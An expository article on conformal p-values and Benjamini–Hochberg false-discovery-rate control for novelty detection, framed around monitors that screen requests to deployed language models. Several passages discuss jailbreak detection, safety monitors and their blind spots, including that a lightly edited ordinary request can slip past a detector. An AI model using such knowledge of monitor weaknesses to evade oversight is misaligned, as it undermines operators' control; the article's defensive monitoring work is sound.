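# Conformal and false-discovery-rate guarantees for novelty detection

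## Detecting unfamiliar inputs as a testing problem

Novelty detection means deciding whether a new input comes from the same distribution as a reference collection of ordinary inputs. Different fields call it outlier detection, anomaly detection, one-class classification or out-of-distribution detection, and use it to find fraudulent payments, network intrusions, failing machines and abnormal medical results. A detector typically scores how unusual each input looks. Conformal methods turn that score into a p-value by ranking it among the scores of held-out ordinary inputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then uses the p-values of a whole batch to choose which inputs to flag, limiting the average share of flags that are false alarms.

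Novelty detectors are useful to operators of large language models because nobody can list every kind of harmful request in advance. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) train a detector only on acceptable prompts and treat any large deviation as a potential threat. They argue that attackers invent new kinds of prompts faster than filters trained on known attacks can adapt. They also claim that jailbreaks and similar attacks are out-of-distribution by definition, which is too strong as a general rule because a harmful request can use ordinary phrasing. Harmless requests can also be unfamiliar, for example when they are in a language that doesn't appear in the operator's logs. In statistics, a novelty is an input from any distribution other than the familiar one, whether or not it is dangerous.

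### A monitor, its score and its data

Suppose an operator screens the requests that reach a deployed AI model. The operator has set aside n = 999 familiar requests from past traffic as calibration inputs. New requests, the test inputs, arrive in batches of m = 1,000. In each batch, 950 are familiar, meaning that they come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, and 50 are novel. The operator does not know how many requests are novel or which ones they are.

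In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a gate of this kind for language-model services. Their motivating example is a shop's assistant that handles order tracking and returns. If a customer asks it for medical advice, the service should reject the request before using compute on an answer. The gate scores each request from the model's internal activations and works within a preset limit on wrongly rejecting supported requests.

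The score is a single number, larger for inputs that look more unusual. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, describe several common choices. One is the negative of a classifier's highest class probability, which is larger when the classifier is less confident. Another is the distance from the input to the nearest training example, measured in an intermediate layer of a neural network. A third is a generative model's error in reconstructing the input.

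The procedure uses three separate datasets. The operator fits the detector on training data, uses calibration data to learn what scores familiar requests receive, and applies the result to test data, which are the incoming batches. The detector must not have trained on the calibration requests. A detector adapts to its training examples and tends to give them lower scores than fresh examples of the same kind, so a familiar new request ranked against the training examples would look more unusual than it is. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that, after training, the same fixed rule scores both the calibration and the test inputs, which makes the two sets of scores comparable. Li and colleagues use 70 percent of their familiar data for training, 10 percent for calibration, and the last 20 percent to check how often the finished gate rejects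 familiar requests.

### Why a raw threshold has no known false-alarm rate

A detector's scores only rank inputs. If one request scores 0.8 and another 0.7, the operator knows that the detector rates the first as stranger, but not how often familiar requests score 0.8 or more. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that detection algorithms do not come with a null distribution, which is the distribution of scores over familiar inputs. Without it, the operator can only guess the false-alarm rate at any threshold.

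The usual benchmark figures do not fill the gap. Researchers mostly report AUROC, which is the probability that a random novelty outscores a random familiar input, and the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of a chosen set of novelties. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it does not specify which one to use. Setting the 95 percent threshold requires examples of novelties, and a different set would give a different threshold. A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms at the threshold used. On Banking77, a collection of bank customers' queries, Li and colleagues treated 38 kinds of query as familiar and 39 as novel. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.958, but catching 95 percent of the novel queries meant rejecting 18 percent of the familiar ones.

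An operator might instead tune the threshold on a labelled validation set until it gives the desired rate. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested this on a phishing filter. They tuned thresholds for three scoring models to a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, then measured the rate on 3,911 legitimate test emails. It was 0.8 percent with fine-tuned BERT (a small language model), 1.5 percent with GPT-4o and 4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Much of Claude's overshoot probably comes from its coarse scores. Claude returned only 11 distinct values, compared with 1,176 for BERT, so large groups of emails tied and the threshold could move only in jumps. Even with finer scores, a tuned threshold rests on an estimate, and nothing bounds how far the true rate may exceed it. Conformal calibration on 2,000 separate legitimate emails reduced Claude's false-alarm rate to 0.8 percent,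 but the share of malicious emails caught also fell, from 93.8 to 87.5 percent.

### Hypotheses, p-values and errors

Bates and colleagues run a statistical test on each input. The null hypothesis is that the input comes from the familiar distribution, and flagging the input means rejecting that hypothesis. If an input is not flagged, its score was not extreme enough to reject the hypothesis, but this does not establish that the input is familiar.

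A number between 0 and 1 is a p-value if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that it is t or less is at most t, for every t. The conformal p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as large as the request's score, divided by n + 1. With 999 calibration requests, it changes in steps of 0.001, and flagging at p ≤ 0.01 means flagging every request that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score. The operator still uses a threshold on the score, but now has a provable limit on the false-alarm rate. Bista and colleagues warn against reading the p-value as the probability that an email is phishing, because it only reflects where the email's score ranks among the scores of legitimate emails.

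The monitor makes a type I error, or false alarm, when it flags a familiar request, and a type II error, or miss, when it fails to flag a novel one. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a familiar request. Power is the probability that it flags a novel request or, over a batch, the expected share of novel requests that it flags. The miss rate is one minus the power. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies the same two errors to a monitor that watches a sequence step by step, with an alarm at any step counting as a flag. The classes there are safe and unsafe, so every miss lets something unsafe through, whereas a request missed by a novelty detector may be unusual but harmless.

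Suppose the operator flags at p ≤ 0.01 and one batch comes out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Novel | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The ten false alarms make up 10/950, or about 1.1 percent, of the familiar requests, close to the 1 percent that the cut-off is designed to give. They also make up 10/40, or 25 percent, of the flagged requests. This second figure is the false discovery proportion (FDP), the share of flagged inputs in one batch that are familiar, which is set to zero if the monitor flags nothing. The detector missed 20/50, or 40 percent, of the novelties. The false-alarm rate divides by the number of familiar requests, the FDP by the number flagged and the miss rate by the number of novel ones, so a good value for one does not guarantee a good value for the others. If the detector had found only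 5 of the 50 novelties, the false-alarm rate would have stayed the same, but the FDP would have risen to 10/15, or 67 percent.

The FDP also depends on how common novelties are. In the phishing study, with BERT scores and conformal calibration, fewer than 1 percent of the flagged emails were legitimate when malicious emails made up half the test set. Bista and colleagues then reduced the malicious emails to 2 percent of the total, which is closer to the share in a real inbox. The false-alarm rate stayed at 0.6 percent, but about 22 percent of the flagged emails were legitimate.

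### Many requests at once

If the operator flags every request with p ≤ 0.01, each of the 950 familiar requests in a batch has up to a 1 percent chance of being flagged. The operator should therefore expect up to 950 × 0.01 = 9.5 false alarms per batch, or up to 950 over a hundred batches. If the 950 decisions were independent and each had the full 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a batch would exceed 99.99 percent. Statisticians call this the multiplicity problem, in which an error rate that is small for one test produces many errors over a thousand tests.

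The classical remedy limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm in the batch. To keep it at 5 percent, the operator can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, and flag only requests with p ≤ 0.00005. In the running example, this rule would never flag anything, because the smallest p-value that 999 calibration requests can produce is 1/1,000. The operator would need at least 19,999 calibration requests to get a p-value as low as 0.00005.

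Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that many applications do not need such strict control. One wrong rejection out of two seriously weakens a conclusion, but one out of fifty does much less damage. They gave the example of a laboratory that screens many chemicals as possible drugs. It wants to find as many candidates as possible and can tolerate some false leads, as long as they do not overwhelm the follow-up work. Reviewing flagged requests involves the same tradeoff, and Hennhöfer and colleagues interpret the FDP as the share of investigation effort that is wasted.

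Benjamini and Hochberg therefore proposed to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected value of the FDP. Writing V for the number of false alarms in a batch and R for the number of flags,

FDP = V / max(R, 1) and FDR = E[FDP].

Benjamini and Hochberg would have preferred to limit the FDP in every batch, but no procedure that ever flags anything can do so. In a batch with no novelties, a single flag makes the FDP equal to 1. The FDR, which is the average FDP, can still be small because the procedure can flag nothing in most such batches. When every request is familiar, the FDR equals the probability of raising any false alarm, so a monitor that holds its FDR at 10 percent flags nothing in at least 90 percent of these batches. The rule p ≤ 0.01 falls far short of this, since it raises a false alarm in nearly every one. When novelties are present, the FDR is at most the family-wise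 error rate and often well below it, so a procedure that controls only the FDR can have more power. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gains this power by choosing its p-value cut-off from the whole batch, while keeping the FDR at or below a target level α.

An FDR of 10 percent is an average across batches, so the share of false flags in today's batch can be higher or lower. For example, a monitor whose flags were all correct in nine batches and all wrong in the tenth would have an average FDP of 10 percent over those ten. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) treats this reliance on an average as a limitation of existing methods and turns to bounds on the FDP itself.

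### Origins

Conformal prediction grew out of machine learning in the late 1990s, and its standard account is *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2022), first published in 2005. The original method, as Shafer and Vovk (2008) describe it in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, measures how unusual an example looks beside earlier ones and uses this to predict a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability. Conformal anomaly detection uses the same kind of measure without predicting labels. Vovk and others published an early version in 2003, and from 2010 Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman developed the idea for ship surveillance. According to the thesis *Anomaly detection in trajectory data for surveillance applications*, a few human analysts watch the 3,000 to 4,000 commercial vessels typically present in the Baltic Sea, and they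 cannot investigate many false alarms. Laxhammar and Falkman (2012), in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, review the conformal anomaly detector, which compares each new track with all earlier ones and flags it when its p-value falls below a threshold ε. Over time, the share of normal tracks that it flags should settle near ε. Laxhammar and Falkman caution that a badly chosen measure may miss subtle but important anomalies.

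That detector recomputes the score of every stored example whenever a new one arrives. An inductive version, which Laxhammar and Falkman published in 2015, avoids this by fitting the score once and ranking new inputs against a fixed calibration set. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) uses this version to detect out-of-domain inputs to specialised language models. These detectors bound the false-alarm probability for one input at a time. Bates and colleagues studied batches of inputs, where the p-values are not independent because they all depend on the same calibration scores. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 proof that their procedure controls the FDR assumed independence, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure also controls the FDR for conformal p-values, on average over the draw of the calibration set.

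## The conformal p-value and what exchangeability guarantees

The limit on false alarms assumes only that the data are exchangeable, so it needs no model of what familiar requests look like. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls a set of random variables exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in every order. If the monitor's 999 calibration requests and one new familiar request are exchangeable, someone who reads all 1,000 on shuffled cards has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking out the new one.

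### Exchangeable, independent and similar-looking data

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. If an operator draws 1,000 requests at random from a fixed log, without replacement, each draw changes what remains, so the draws are dependent. Every order is still equally likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe Pólya's urn, which starts with marbles of two colours. Someone repeatedly draws a marble at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Each draw makes the drawn colour more likely next time, yet the sequence of colours is exchangeable.

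Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, give an example with correlated normal data. In one dimension, each familiar input is

Zᵢ = √ρ · ξ + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ,

where ξ and all the εᵢ are independent standard normal variables and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Every input contains the same ξ, so any two have correlation ρ. Relabelling the inputs changes nothing, so they are exchangeable.

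Suppose the score is Zᵢ itself, ρ = 0.5 and ξ happens to equal 2. Every familiar score then rises by about 1.4. A test that flagged scores in the top 5 percent of the known standard normal distribution would flag about 37 percent of familiar inputs in this batch. A conformal test at p ≤ 0.05 would still flag 5 percent, because the calibration scores rise by the same amount and the ranks don't change. In simulations of this model, Marandon and colleagues found that a variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure stayed within its target FDR with conformal p-values but substantially exceeded it at high correlations with p-values from the normal distribution.

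Now suppose the calibration inputs come from Monday and the test inputs from Tuesday, and each day has its own independent ξ. Every input still has a standard normal distribution, so over many weeks the Monday and Tuesday histograms would match. But the inputs are not exchangeable, because two inputs from the same day resemble each other more than two from different days. With a large calibration set and ρ = 0.5, the rule p ≤ 0.05 would flag about 17 percent of familiar inputs on average. Checking that the calibration data look like the test data therefore does not establish exchangeability.

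For a batch, Marandon and colleagues require only that the calibration inputs and the familiar test inputs are exchangeable with one another, given the novelties, so the novelties do not have to be exchangeable with either.

### The rank proof

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of a new request. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of i ≤ n with Sᵢ ≥ Sₙ₊₁) / (n + 1).

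Suppose first that no two scores are equal. If the new request is familiar, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, so the new score is equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. If it ranks r-th from the top, p equals r/(n + 1). The event p ≤ t therefore means that the new score is among the top ⌊t(n + 1)⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and

P(p ≤ t) = ⌊t(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ t.

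With 999 calibration requests, P(p ≤ 0.01) is exactly 10/1,000. This probability is taken over the draw of both the calibration set and the new request.

Ties need a slightly longer argument. For each of the n + 1 inputs, let pᵢ be the fraction of all n + 1 scores, including its own, that are at least Sᵢ. For the new request, this is the conformal p-value. Let K be the number of inputs with pᵢ ≤ t. If there are any, the one with the lowest score has a pᵢ of at least K/(n + 1), because all K of them score at least as high as it does. Its pᵢ is also at most t, so K is at most t(n + 1). By exchangeability, every input has the same probability of having pᵢ ≤ t, so that probability is E[K]/(n + 1), which is at most t.

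This proof requires the formula to use ≥, so that it counts scores tied with the new request's score. Marandon and colleagues use >, which makes no difference in their setting because they assume that ties never occur. But if a detector gave every request the same score, > would give every request the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), whereas ≥ would give them all p = 1 and the monitor would flag nothing.

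The "plus one" counts the new request as a member of the list. Without it, a familiar request would get a p-value of zero whenever it outscored all 999 calibration requests, which happens with probability 1/1,000. At the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.00005 from the earlier example, the false-alarm rate would be 20 times its supposed limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that statisticians commonly left out the same correction in permutation tests that sample random reorderings, until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 that omitting it can cause extreme violations of the error rate.

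The guarantee is also close to exact when there are no ties. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives a lower bound of ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1) on the false-alarm rate at cut-off α, which is more than α − 1/(n + 1). With 999 calibration requests, the monitor's false-alarm rate is therefore less than 0.001 below the permitted rate. At α = 0.01, the actual rate is 1/151, or about 0.7 percent, with 150 requests, and zero with fewer than 99. Ties can lower the rate further, by up to the probability that the new score equals a calibration score. Breaking ties at random avoids this reduction.

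The proof does not depend on how good the score is. A detector that gave each request a random number would satisfy the same limit on false alarms, but it would flag novelties no more often than familiar requests. Hennhöfer and colleagues also state that a detector's ability to separate novel from familiar requests affects power but is not part of the validity argument.

### What the score may depend on

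The proof requires exchangeable scores, but the operator assumes that the requests are exchangeable. Whether exchangeable requests produce exchangeable scores depends on how the operator built the detector.

A split conformal p-value uses separate training and calibration sets, as the monitor has done so far. The detector is fixed after training, so exchangeable requests get exchangeable scores. The training data do not have to be independent of the other data. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is enough for the calibration and test inputs to be exchangeable given the training data, which holds whenever all three datasets are exchangeable together.

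To compute a full conformal p-value for each new request, the operator fits the detector on that request and all the familiar data, setting none aside. The operator then scores all these inputs and ranks the new request's score among them. The comparison is fair because the detector has trained on the new request as well as the familiar data, but the fitting method must ignore the order of the data. The early ship-surveillance detector worked this way.

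Suppose the operator has 2,000 familiar requests. An even split leaves 1,000 for training and 1,000 for calibration, so the p-value moves in steps of 1/1,001. The full method uses all 2,000 for both purposes, so its steps are 1/2,001. But it may need a separate fit for each of the 1,000 new requests in a batch, while the split method needs only one. Lee, Popov and Ren (2025), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, add that a random split makes the set of flagged inputs unstable, and that an analyst could exploit this by trying different splits until one gave the desired result. According to *Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values* (2023), full conformal p-values are more stable but depend on one another in more complicated ways. This makes it hard to control the FDR without losing a lot of power or doing a great deal of computation. Hennhöfer and colleagues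 also describe compromises based on cross-validation and bootstrap resampling, which reuse the familiar data but lack the split method's exact guarantee.

Marandon and colleagues give a general condition under which the score may use the training data in any way, but reordering the pooled calibration and test inputs must not change it. A detector can therefore learn from the test inputs, as long as its training does not distinguish them from the calibration inputs.

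Tuning a detector on the calibration set alone violates this condition, because swapping a calibration request with a new one could change the detector. In an extreme case, the detector memorises the calibration requests and scores each of them 0 and everything else 1. Every new familiar request that is not an exact copy then gets the smallest possible p-value, and the monitor flags it.

Choosing between finished detectors by their calibration scores is a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose an operator has two detectors whose scores for familiar requests are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The operator keeps the one with the lower maximum score on the 999 calibration requests, because it seems to recognise familiar traffic better. A new familiar request should score higher than all the calibration requests with probability 0.001. After this selection, the probability is about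 0.0015, and it would be about 0.005 if the operator had chosen from 100 such detectors. The probability rises because the operator picked the detector partly for calibration scores that happened to be low, while the new request's score did not influence the choice.

The operator can avoid the problem by tuning on part of the training data. Alternatively, the operator can tune on the pooled calibration and test inputs, as in a cross-validation method that Marandon and colleagues propose. For batches, Lee and colleagues warn that choosing a model separately for each test input can break FDR control, because it complicates the dependence between the p-values.

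### What the null hypothesis means

The null hypothesis of Bates and colleagues is that the new input comes from the familiar distribution. The rank proof needs only the weaker assumption that the input is exchangeable with the calibration data. Neither hypothesis implies that the input is safe, that it resembles any training example, or that the model will answer it correctly.

*Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (Pournaderi, 2026) contrasts exchangeability with the null hypothesis that an observation follows a fully specified distribution. One application checks a Gaussian risk model of nine currencies. If the model is wrong, the test can reject ordinary days. A conformal test compares each day with past days, so it can classify the same days as ordinary, but this does not show whether the risk model is correct.

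The standard null also concerns the familiar population as a whole. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, point out that a transaction can be common in general but highly unusual for a particular group of users. They therefore test whether one variable has its usual distribution given another. In their bicycle-hire example, rentals tend to peak around 8:00 and 18:00. A detector that used only the number of rentals would score a rush-hour count as ordinary even at 3:00, but a test that accounts for the time could flag it.

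In the sequential setting, with ties broken at random, exchangeability makes the p-values uniform, but they can also be uniform without it, so monitoring them cannot confirm that exchangeability holds. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the data distribution can change drastically while the p-values remain uniform.

### Hard cases

Suppose that 1 in 500 familiar requests is in Welsh, and that the detector scores Welsh requests above all others. The calibration set will contain about two of them. A new Welsh request outscores all the non-Welsh ones, so its p-value will almost certainly be below 0.01, and the monitor will flag it even though it is familiar. The overall false-alarm rate is still at most 1 percent, since the guarantee averages over all familiar requests, but the rate for Welsh requests is close to 100 percent. To limit the Welsh rate, the operator could calibrate separately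 on Welsh requests, but would need at least 99 of them for the monitor to be able to flag a new one at p ≤ 0.01.

Harmful requests can be familiar. Lee and colleagues treat detecting malicious prompts as a novelty problem, with benign prompts as the reference data and malicious ones as the outliers. This requires the reference data to be benign. If past traffic included requests for help with writing malware, and the operator left them in the calibration set, a new request from the same source is an inlier. Flagging it counts as a false alarm, even if a reviewer would find the flag useful. If the operator removes such requests from the reference data, new ones are novelties by definition, but the detector may still give them ordinary scores. Similarly, a common question is familiar even if the model always answers it wrongly.

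The null hypothesis is that a request came from the familiar distribution, not that it is close to familiar requests. If an attacker copies an ordinary request and changes a few words, the result is a novelty because it did not come from that distribution. It will probably still get an ordinary score because it is so close to a familiar request.

Duplicates in the calibration set can also invalidate the p-values, although popular requests that recur equally often in calibration and in use do not. Suppose a logging fault stores every calibration request three times, so that the 999 entries contain only 333 distinct requests, while each new request arrives once. A new familiar request then scores higher than all of them with probability 1/334, about three times the nominal rate of 1/1,000. At p ≤ 0.01 the excess is smaller, because the false-alarm rate is 4/334, or about 1.2 percent. Near-copies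 of training requests cause a similar problem if they appear in the calibration set but not in new traffic, because the detector gives them unusually low scores.

Successive requests from one user are often related, and Hennhöfer and colleagues note that such serial dependence violates the symmetry that standard conformal methods need. How much this matters depends on how the operator samples requests. Suppose the calibration set contains one randomly chosen request from each of 999 users, and the monitor then tests two randomly chosen requests from one new user. Each test request on its own is exchangeable with the calibration requests, so its p-value is valid. But the two are not jointly exchangeable with the calibration requests, because they resemble each other more than requests from different users do. The guarantee for a whole batch therefore does not follow from the usual assumption.

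The individual p-values can also be invalid. If the operator calibrates only on the first request of each session, follow-up requests such as "make it shorter" come from a different distribution, and the monitor may flag many of them. The same can happen if all the calibration requests come from a few heavy users. One solution is to treat each user's whole session as a single input and calibrate on whole sessions from other users, but then the monitor can't test a session until it ends.

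## Controlling false discoveries across many inputs

The share of flags that are false depends on how many novelties the batch contains, so no fixed p-value cut-off limits it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) therefore sets a new cut-off for each batch. Recent work, such as Wu and colleagues', still starts from BH applied to conformal p-values.

### The procedure

For m test inputs and a target FDR of α, BH has four steps:

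1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and write p₍ₖ₎ for the k-th.
2. Compare each p₍ₖ₎ with its own cut-off, αk/m.
3. Find the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ αk/m, and call it k̂.
4. Flag the k̂ inputs with the smallest p-values. If no p-value meets its cut-off, flag nothing.

The cut-off rises with k because a longer list of flags can include more false alarms at the same proportion. Suppose an operator has n = 99 calibration inputs, a batch of m = 10 test inputs and a target of α = 0.2. The cut-offs are then 0.02k:

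| k | p-value | Cut-off | Meets it? | Estimated FDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | yes | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.06 | no | 0.233 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | yes | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.10 | no | 0.420 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.12 | no | 0.567 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.14 | no | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.16 | no | 0.775 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.18 | no | 0.856 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | no | 0.900 |

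The largest k whose p-value meets its cut-off is 4, so BH flags four inputs. The third p-value exceeds its cut-off of 0.06, but BH still flags that input because the fourth p-value meets its cut-off of 0.08. In effect, BH flags every input with p ≤ 0.08. A rule that started from the smallest p-value and stopped at the first failure would have flagged only two inputs.

### The counting form

The last column of the table gives another way to run the same procedure, directly from the scores. For a score threshold s, compute

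estimated FDP = m/(n + 1) × (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (number of test scores ≥ s).

The procedure then finds the lowest test score at which this estimate is at most α and flags every test input that scores at least that high. In the example, six calibration scores are at least as high as the fourth-highest test score, so the estimate there is 10/100 × 7/4 = 0.175. At the fifth-highest test score, the estimate rises to 10/100 × 21/5 = 0.42, which is above the target.

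The formula estimates the proportion of flags that are false alarms. It uses the calibration scores to estimate what fraction of familiar inputs score s or more, multiplies that fraction by m to get the number of false alarms expected if the whole batch were familiar, and divides by the number of flags. The counting form agrees with BH because p₍ₖ₎ ≤ αk/m is the same condition as m × p₍ₖ₎/k ≤ α. Marandon and colleagues point out that with this form there is no need to compute the p-values, and they trace it to the counting knockoffs procedure, which Weinstein and others introduced in 2017.

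The figure of 0.175 is an estimate, not an upper limit. With four flags, the actual FDP must be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to the monitor's batch of 1,000 requests, in which 40 had p ≤ 0.01. The estimate at that cut-off is 1,000 × 0.01/40 = 0.25, so an operator with a target of 10 percent needs a stricter cut-off. If 30 of those requests had p ≤ 0.003, the estimate would fall to 1,000 × 0.003/30 = 0.1, and BH would flag at least those 30.

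### The guarantee

Let π₀ be the share of the batch that is familiar. For conformal p-values, the bound that Bates and colleagues proved is tighter than α when the batch contains novelties:

FDR ≤ π₀α ≤ α.

The bound holds whatever scores the novelties receive. If six of the ten inputs in the example were familiar, the FDR would be at most 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

A short calculation shows where π₀α comes from. BH flags the k̂ inputs whose p-values are at most t = αk̂/m. If t were fixed, the π₀m familiar inputs would produce at most π₀m × t = π₀αk̂ false alarms on average, which is a fraction π₀α of the k̂ flags. This is not a proof, because k̂, and therefore t, depends on the same p-values. The full proof uses the positive dependence (PRDS) that a shared calibration set creates among the p-values.

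Marandon and colleagues also give a lower bound. If no scores tie, the FDR is exactly π₀α whenever α(n + 1)/m is a whole number. In the example, α(n + 1)/m = 0.2 × 100/10 = 2, so with six familiar inputs the FDR is exactly 0.12. With α = 0.15, α(n + 1)/m is 1.5, and the bounds place the FDR between 0.06 and 0.09.

Hennhöfer and colleagues ran the procedure at α = 0.2 on the public Shuttle benchmark dataset, with 1,000 calibration inputs. The detector found 99 percent of the anomalies, and 18 percent of its flags were false. This result illustrates the guarantee but cannot confirm it, because a single run gives only one value of the FDP.

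### Estimating the familiar share

BH is stricter than necessary when a batch contains many novelties. If half the inputs are novel, a target of 0.2 holds the FDR to 0.1. An operator who knew π₀ could run BH at level α/π₀ and use the whole allowance. Storey's correction replaces the unknown π₀ with an estimate. The operator picks a number λ between 0 and 1, often 0.5, and computes

π̂₀ = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ)).

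The p-values of familiar inputs are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a fraction of about 1 − λ lie above a threshold λ. If the detector works well, few novelties have p-values that large. Dividing the number of p-values above λ by 1 − λ therefore gives a rough estimate of the number of familiar inputs. Novelties with ordinary scores add to the count, which raises the estimate and makes the procedure more cautious.

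In the example, three p-values exceed 0.5, so π̂₀ = 4/5 = 0.8 and BH runs at level 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. This raises the fifth cut-off from 0.10 to 0.125. BH still flags four inputs because the fifth p-value is 0.21, but it would have flagged the fifth input if its p-value had been 0.12. The correction can also reduce the number of flags. If five p-values had exceeded 0.5 and the smallest five had stayed the same, the estimate would have been 1.2, the level would have dropped to about 0.167, and BH would have flagged only two inputs.

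If 95 percent of a monitor's traffic is familiar, even a perfect estimate would raise the level only from 0.1 to about 0.105. The correction helps more when novelties make up a large part of the batch.

Storey's correction can push the FDR above α when p-values are positively dependent, but Bates and colleagues proved that this does not happen with conformal p-values, provided λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1). Marandon and colleagues extended the result from independent to exchangeable data, and proved the same for an estimate of π₀ based on a single ranked p-value.

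### Interpreting the FDR

With an FDR target of 10 percent, the share of familiar requests that the monitor flags can be far below 10 percent, and it depends on how many novelties the batch contains. Suppose a batch of 1,000 requests contains 30 novelties, all of which outscore every familiar request. At α = 0.1, BH sets a p-value cut-off of about 0.003 and flags about 3 of the 970 familiar requests. If the batch contains 300 such novelties instead, the cut-off rises to about 0.03, and BH flags about 23 of the 700 familiar requests. The FDR stays below 10 percent in both cases, but a familiar request is about ten times as likely to be flagged in the second batch.

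Whether BH flags an input therefore depends on the rest of the batch. In the worked example, it flagged two inputs with p-values of 0.07. If the two p-values of 0.01 had been 0.50 instead, BH would have flagged nothing.

The FDR describes the whole list of flags, so the chance that a particular flag is wrong can be higher or lower. If the operator in the example had flagged only the first two inputs, the expected number of false alarms would have been at most about 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. For all four it is about 10 × 0.07 = 0.7. The last two flags account for the difference of 0.6, or 30 percent each, compared with an estimate of 17.5 percent for the whole list. These figures are crude with so little data, but flags near the cut-off are typically less reliable than flags far beyond it.

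The local FDR is the probability that an input is familiar given its observed value. Estimating it requires a model of how familiar and novel inputs are distributed, along with the share of inputs that are familiar. Marandon and colleagues warn that such models tend to be fragile even in moderately high dimensions and that the resulting procedure can then exceed its target FDR.

The FDR of an all-familiar batch is the probability that it raises any alarm, so BH with the settings of the worked example raises an alarm in exactly 20 percent of such batches. Suppose novelties are rare, and the monitor screens 100 batches at α = 0.1 of which only one contains novelties. Up to about ten of the other 99 will raise alarms, all of them false. Most of the batches that reach a reviewer then contain nothing novel. The average FDP over all 100 batches is still only about 10 percent, because each batch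 without flags counts as zero.

### Batches and streams

BH needs every p-value in the batch before it can decide about any request. A deployed monitor usually receives requests one at a time and may have to allow or block each one immediately. If it waits for a batch of 1,000, the first request is held up until the last one arrives.

Very small batches do not solve the problem. With m = 1, BH flags every request with p ≤ α. At α = 0.1, it would raise about 95 false alarms among 950 familiar requests. Even if the monitor also caught all 50 novelties, 66 percent of its flags would be false. The guarantee holds for each one-request batch but not for the pooled flags.

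The operator could instead rerun BH on everything received so far, but this can reverse earlier decisions. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*, give an example with α = 0.1. The first p-value is 0.1, so BH flags that input. The second is 0.2, and with two inputs the cut-offs become 0.05 and 0.10, so BH withdraws the first flag. Withdrawing a flag does little good if the operator has already blocked the request. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) allows such revisions for recent points in a time series. It applies a modified BH to short stretches of the series, aiming to control the FDR of the whole series, and warns that the error rates are very sensitive to the size of the calibration set.

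Online FDR rules give each request a cut-off as it arrives. One rule that works with conformal p-values is LOND, which flags the t-th request if

pₜ ≤ αγₜ × (number of earlier flags + 1),

where the weights γₜ are non-negative numbers, fixed in advance, that add up to at most 1. *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* (2018) contains a proof that LOND keeps the FDR at or below α at every fixed time under PRDS. That covers conformal p-values from one fixed calibration set. When the form of dependence is unknown, Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, describe a stricter version that typically divides the cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which is about 7.5 by the thousandth request.

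LOND's cut-offs can be too small for conformal p-values to reach. If the monitor spreads its weights equally over 1,000 requests at α = 0.1, the first cut-off is 0.0001. The smallest p-value that 999 calibration requests can produce is 0.001, so LOND never flags anything, as with the Bonferroni correction. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024) proposes a rule, online BH, that can flag earlier requests but never withdraws a flag. With the same weights, it would flag ten requests with p = 0.001 when the tenth arrived. Online BH also controls the FDR at every fixed time under PRDS. If the operator chooses when to stop by looking at the results, for example at the hundredth flag, the bound rises to α(1 + ln(1/α)), or 0.33 for α = 0.1. Liu and colleagues apply online BH to conformal p-values for the related task of selecting promising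 candidates, such as job applicants, and caution that their guarantee does not hold if the data distribution shifts.

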